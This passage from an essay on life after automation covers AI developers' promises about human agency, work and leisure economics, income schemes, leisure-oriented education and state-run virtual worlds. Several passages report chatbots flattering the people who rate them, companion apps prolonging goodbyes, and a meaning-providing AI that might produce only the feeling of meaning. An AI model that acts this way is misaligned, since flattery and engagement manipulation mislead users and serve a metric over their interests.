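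None of this applies to Ana if she approves of her life on reflection. To justify interfering with her, a government would have to claim that knowledge and achievement are good for her whether or not she wants them, and most liberal states avoid such claims about adults.

### What developers promise

Companies can change their products for adults without coercing anyone. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to what a person intends. OpenAI had already made a similar promise about Sora's feed.

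A description of how a model should behave does not show what the company rewards in training, and training can produce behavior the company did not intend, such as the flattery OpenAI had to withdraw from ChatGPT in 2025. To check the commitment to human agency, outside researchers could tell a chatbot that they want to learn a subject, then press it for answers and record how often it provides them. They could also say goodbye and see whether it tries to prolong the conversation, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. To check whether the company drops a change that raises daily use when users later regret the extra time, an auditor would need the results of the company's internal tests, including those that led it to cancel a feature.

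Platforms probably hold better evidence than anyone outside them. According to a Bloomberg report that Martin describes, TikTok made changes intended to break up repetitive feeds but withheld them from about 10% of its users, who served as a control group. The company could therefore compare the two groups and publish the results. The KIDS Act would require very large providers to submit their plans for protecting children to an outside auditor, but nobody has proposed a similar audit of the promises they make about adults.

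### When it makes sense to stop working

If work paid less, a government could try to keep people in jobs. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, ask when that would be a mistake. They imagine a planner who decides how much each person works in order to maximize total wellbeing. As machines produce more, the planner gradually phases out work, starting with people who produce little and enjoy work least. Many welfare systems instead push those people into jobs.

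The reasoning compares an hour of work with an hour of leisure. Suppose Ben's work produces $20 an hour, and an hour of leisure gives him 10 units of wellbeing. While he is poor, each extra dollar is worth one unit to him, so an hour of work is worth 20 units and he should work. Once machines provide him with a good income, an extra dollar may be worth only 0.2 units. An hour of work is then worth 4 units, and he is better off taking the leisure. If machines also reduce the value of what he produces to $5 an hour, an hour of work is worth 1 unit.

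Pay is not the only thing Ben gets from a job. Suppose each hour also gives him structure and company worth 7 units. The total is 11, so he should carry on even though he hardly needs the money. Korinek and Juelfs see only two cases in which the government should encourage him:

- Ben may undervalue the benefits. If he thinks the structure and company are worth 3, he counts a total of 7, quits, and ends up 1 unit worse off for every hour. Economists call this an internality.
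- Other people may benefit. If the structure and company are worth only 5 to Ben, he is right to leave, since 9 is less than 10. But if his presence is worth 2 to his colleagues, everyone together loses when he goes. This is an externality, and political stability could be another.

The evidence on unemployment and retirement shows that many people get benefits such as structure and company from work, but not how often people undervalue those benefits. Korinek and Juelfs suspect that in the long run society could find better ways than work to provide structure and company.

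People can also misjudge leisure. Suppose Ben gives up an hour of work worth 9 because he expects an hour at home to be worth 10, but he spends it on a feed he can't put down and gets only 6. A government could subsidise his job, but improving what he does at home would address the problem more directly. The order in which people stop working also matters. Those with the least education and the lowest status would stop first, while most of their neighbours still had jobs, which is when unemployment hurts most.

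### Four ways to provide an income

Once most people need support, Korinek and Juelfs prefer an unconditional basic income to benefits that depend on working. One alternative is a participation income, which the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1996 for people who work, study, volunteer or care for someone. Another is a job guarantee, under which the state offers a paid job to anyone who wants one. A third is to give people an ownership stake that pays them a share of the profits from machines.

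| Scheme | Effect on motivation | Whom people depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Leaves effort to each person | The government that sets the payment |
| Participation income | Pays for approved activities, including study | The government, and the officials who approve activities |
| Job guarantee | Supplies a timetable, colleagues and a wage | The government, as employer |
| Ownership stake | Leaves effort to each person | The companies that earn the profits, and the law that protects owners |

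A participation income is the most direct answer to the claim that people will stop learning, because it would pay them to study when employers no longer do. Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler (2011) tested something similar with teenage girls in Malawi. Some families received cash only if the girl attended school, and others received it regardless. Unconditional cash reduced dropout only 43% as much as conditional cash, and girls who had to attend school to get the money did better in English reading. But the condition also cut off the girls who needed help most. Among girls who left school, those who kept receiving money were much less likely to marry or become pregnant.

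Paying people to study could also weaken their interest in it, as the certificates did for children who liked to draw. Officials would also have to check that people are really studying. If they accept any claim, the condition has no effect, but careful checks would give them a say over how millions of people spend their days. People might still fake study by leaving an online course video playing in another window.

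There is better evidence that job guarantees improve wellbeing. In 2020 Austria began offering a job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, where Jahoda had studied unemployment 90 years earlier. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly divided the participants into an earlier and a later group. Those who started first had more income and security. They also had more structure to their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose, all things Jahoda thought unemployed people lacked. The study had only about 60 participants.

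Work can even be worth more to people than its pay. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh a job, others the same amount of money without work, and a third group neither. The job improved wellbeing substantially more than the cash did, and 66% of those employed were willing to go on working for a time without pay. Refugees in a camp have very little else to do, so their situation is closer to the empty days that people fear after automation than to a comfortable retirement. Neither study can show whether a job would do as much good if everyone knew that a machine could do it better, since people in Gramatneusiedl, for instance, could believe that their work was useful.

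Whether ownership makes people less dependent depends on who holds the shares. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce employment overall, although it increased part-time work. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. The dividend therefore had no more legal protection than a government benefit. Shares in a person's own name would be harder to take away, but anyone who sold them early to pay a debt would lose the future income.

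### Education for a life of leisure

None of these payments makes anyone curious, but schools could do more for curiosity if they stopped preparing people for jobs, argues Eugene Matusov, who trains teachers at the University of Delaware, in *Envisioning Education in a Post-Work Leisure-Based Society* (2020). He points out that "school" comes from the Greek word for leisure. By leisure he means pursuing what one finds worthwhile, not just having time off. It requires a secure income, good health, resources, other people with similar and different interests, and an education that encourages people to create things of their own.

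Matusov blames the present system for putting students in what he calls survival mode. He asked trainee teachers to write down how they would react to a note on a classroom door saying the class was cancelled. Nearly all said they would be delighted, though they agreed that a cancelled film would disappoint them.

He then tried removing the pressure by giving no grades in some elective courses and letting students choose the topics. This worked well for a few students but badly for many. One student who stopped coming wrote that she loved the subject but had a part-time job, two honours classes and exams to cram for, and had used his class as a cushion. She later said that grades would have made her put in the time but would probably have made her enjoy it much less.

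Matusov concludes that education of this kind can't flourish until people are free of such pressures. The same story also supports a gloomier reading, that people need deadlines even for subjects they love. An exam pulled his student away, and after automation a content feed might do the same. His class can't show whether students without those pressures would keep learning or get distracted, because every student in it also had graded classes.

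Retired people offer a better test. Britain's u3a (formerly the University of the Third Age) runs groups in which people who no longer work full-time teach each other subjects such as Latin and geology, with no exams or qualifications. It has around 400,000 members, equal to about 3% of the number of Britons over 65. Many others learn on their own or through a club, so 3% understates learning in retirement. But u3a's members went to schools that prepared them for work, and a generation raised on Matusov's principles might be keener to learn. On present evidence, free time and open classes are enough to keep a committed minority learning.

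Schools may have more influence on civic life. The Fast Track programme in the United States taught self-control and social skills to young children with behavioural problems in randomly chosen schools. John Holbein (2017) found that participants were 11 to 14 percentage points more likely to vote as adults, even though the programme did not teach politics. Most schools could not easily copy it because it was long and intensive. The result is still some of the best evidence that deliberate effort in childhood can stop losses from building up over a lifetime.

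### Unconditional basic meaning

Soenke Ziesche and Roman Yampolskiy, who write about the long-term risks of AI, worry that AI will deprive people of *ikigai*, the Japanese term for a reason for living. They propose an "unconditional basic meaning" to go with a basic income. The state would give people access to virtual worlds run by AI, where they can find the purpose they once got from work.

The idea has some advantages over leaving the job to entertainment companies. A public service would not need to sell advertising, so it could let people leave when they wanted to. Housebound people could gain a great deal. If Danaher is right about games, difficult tasks in a virtual world can also develop real skill and courage.

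But an AI that provides meaning needs a measure of success. If it counts the hours people spend in the world, it is optimising for engagement at public expense. If it asks people whether their lives feel meaningful, it may learn to produce only the feeling, much as chatbots learned to flatter the people who rated them. The users of such a world would also depend on one provider for both their income and their sense of purpose. A government that cut the service could do more harm than one that cut a pension, and people would have a strong reason not to antagonise it.

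Whether virtual worlds reduce passivity or cause it depends mostly on who else is in them. In a world shared with other people, a player can let down a team, teach a beginner or make a friend who later comes to her wedding. If her world is instead tailored to her and filled with AI characters, no other person needs her to succeed, and the state would be providing the kind of life that the argument warns about.

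A trial could test whether a virtual world adds something to players' lives or only keeps them coming back, as the electrode did. Researchers could give people access for a year, close the world for a month, and see whether players still met their teammates and used what they had learned, or only waited for it to reopen.
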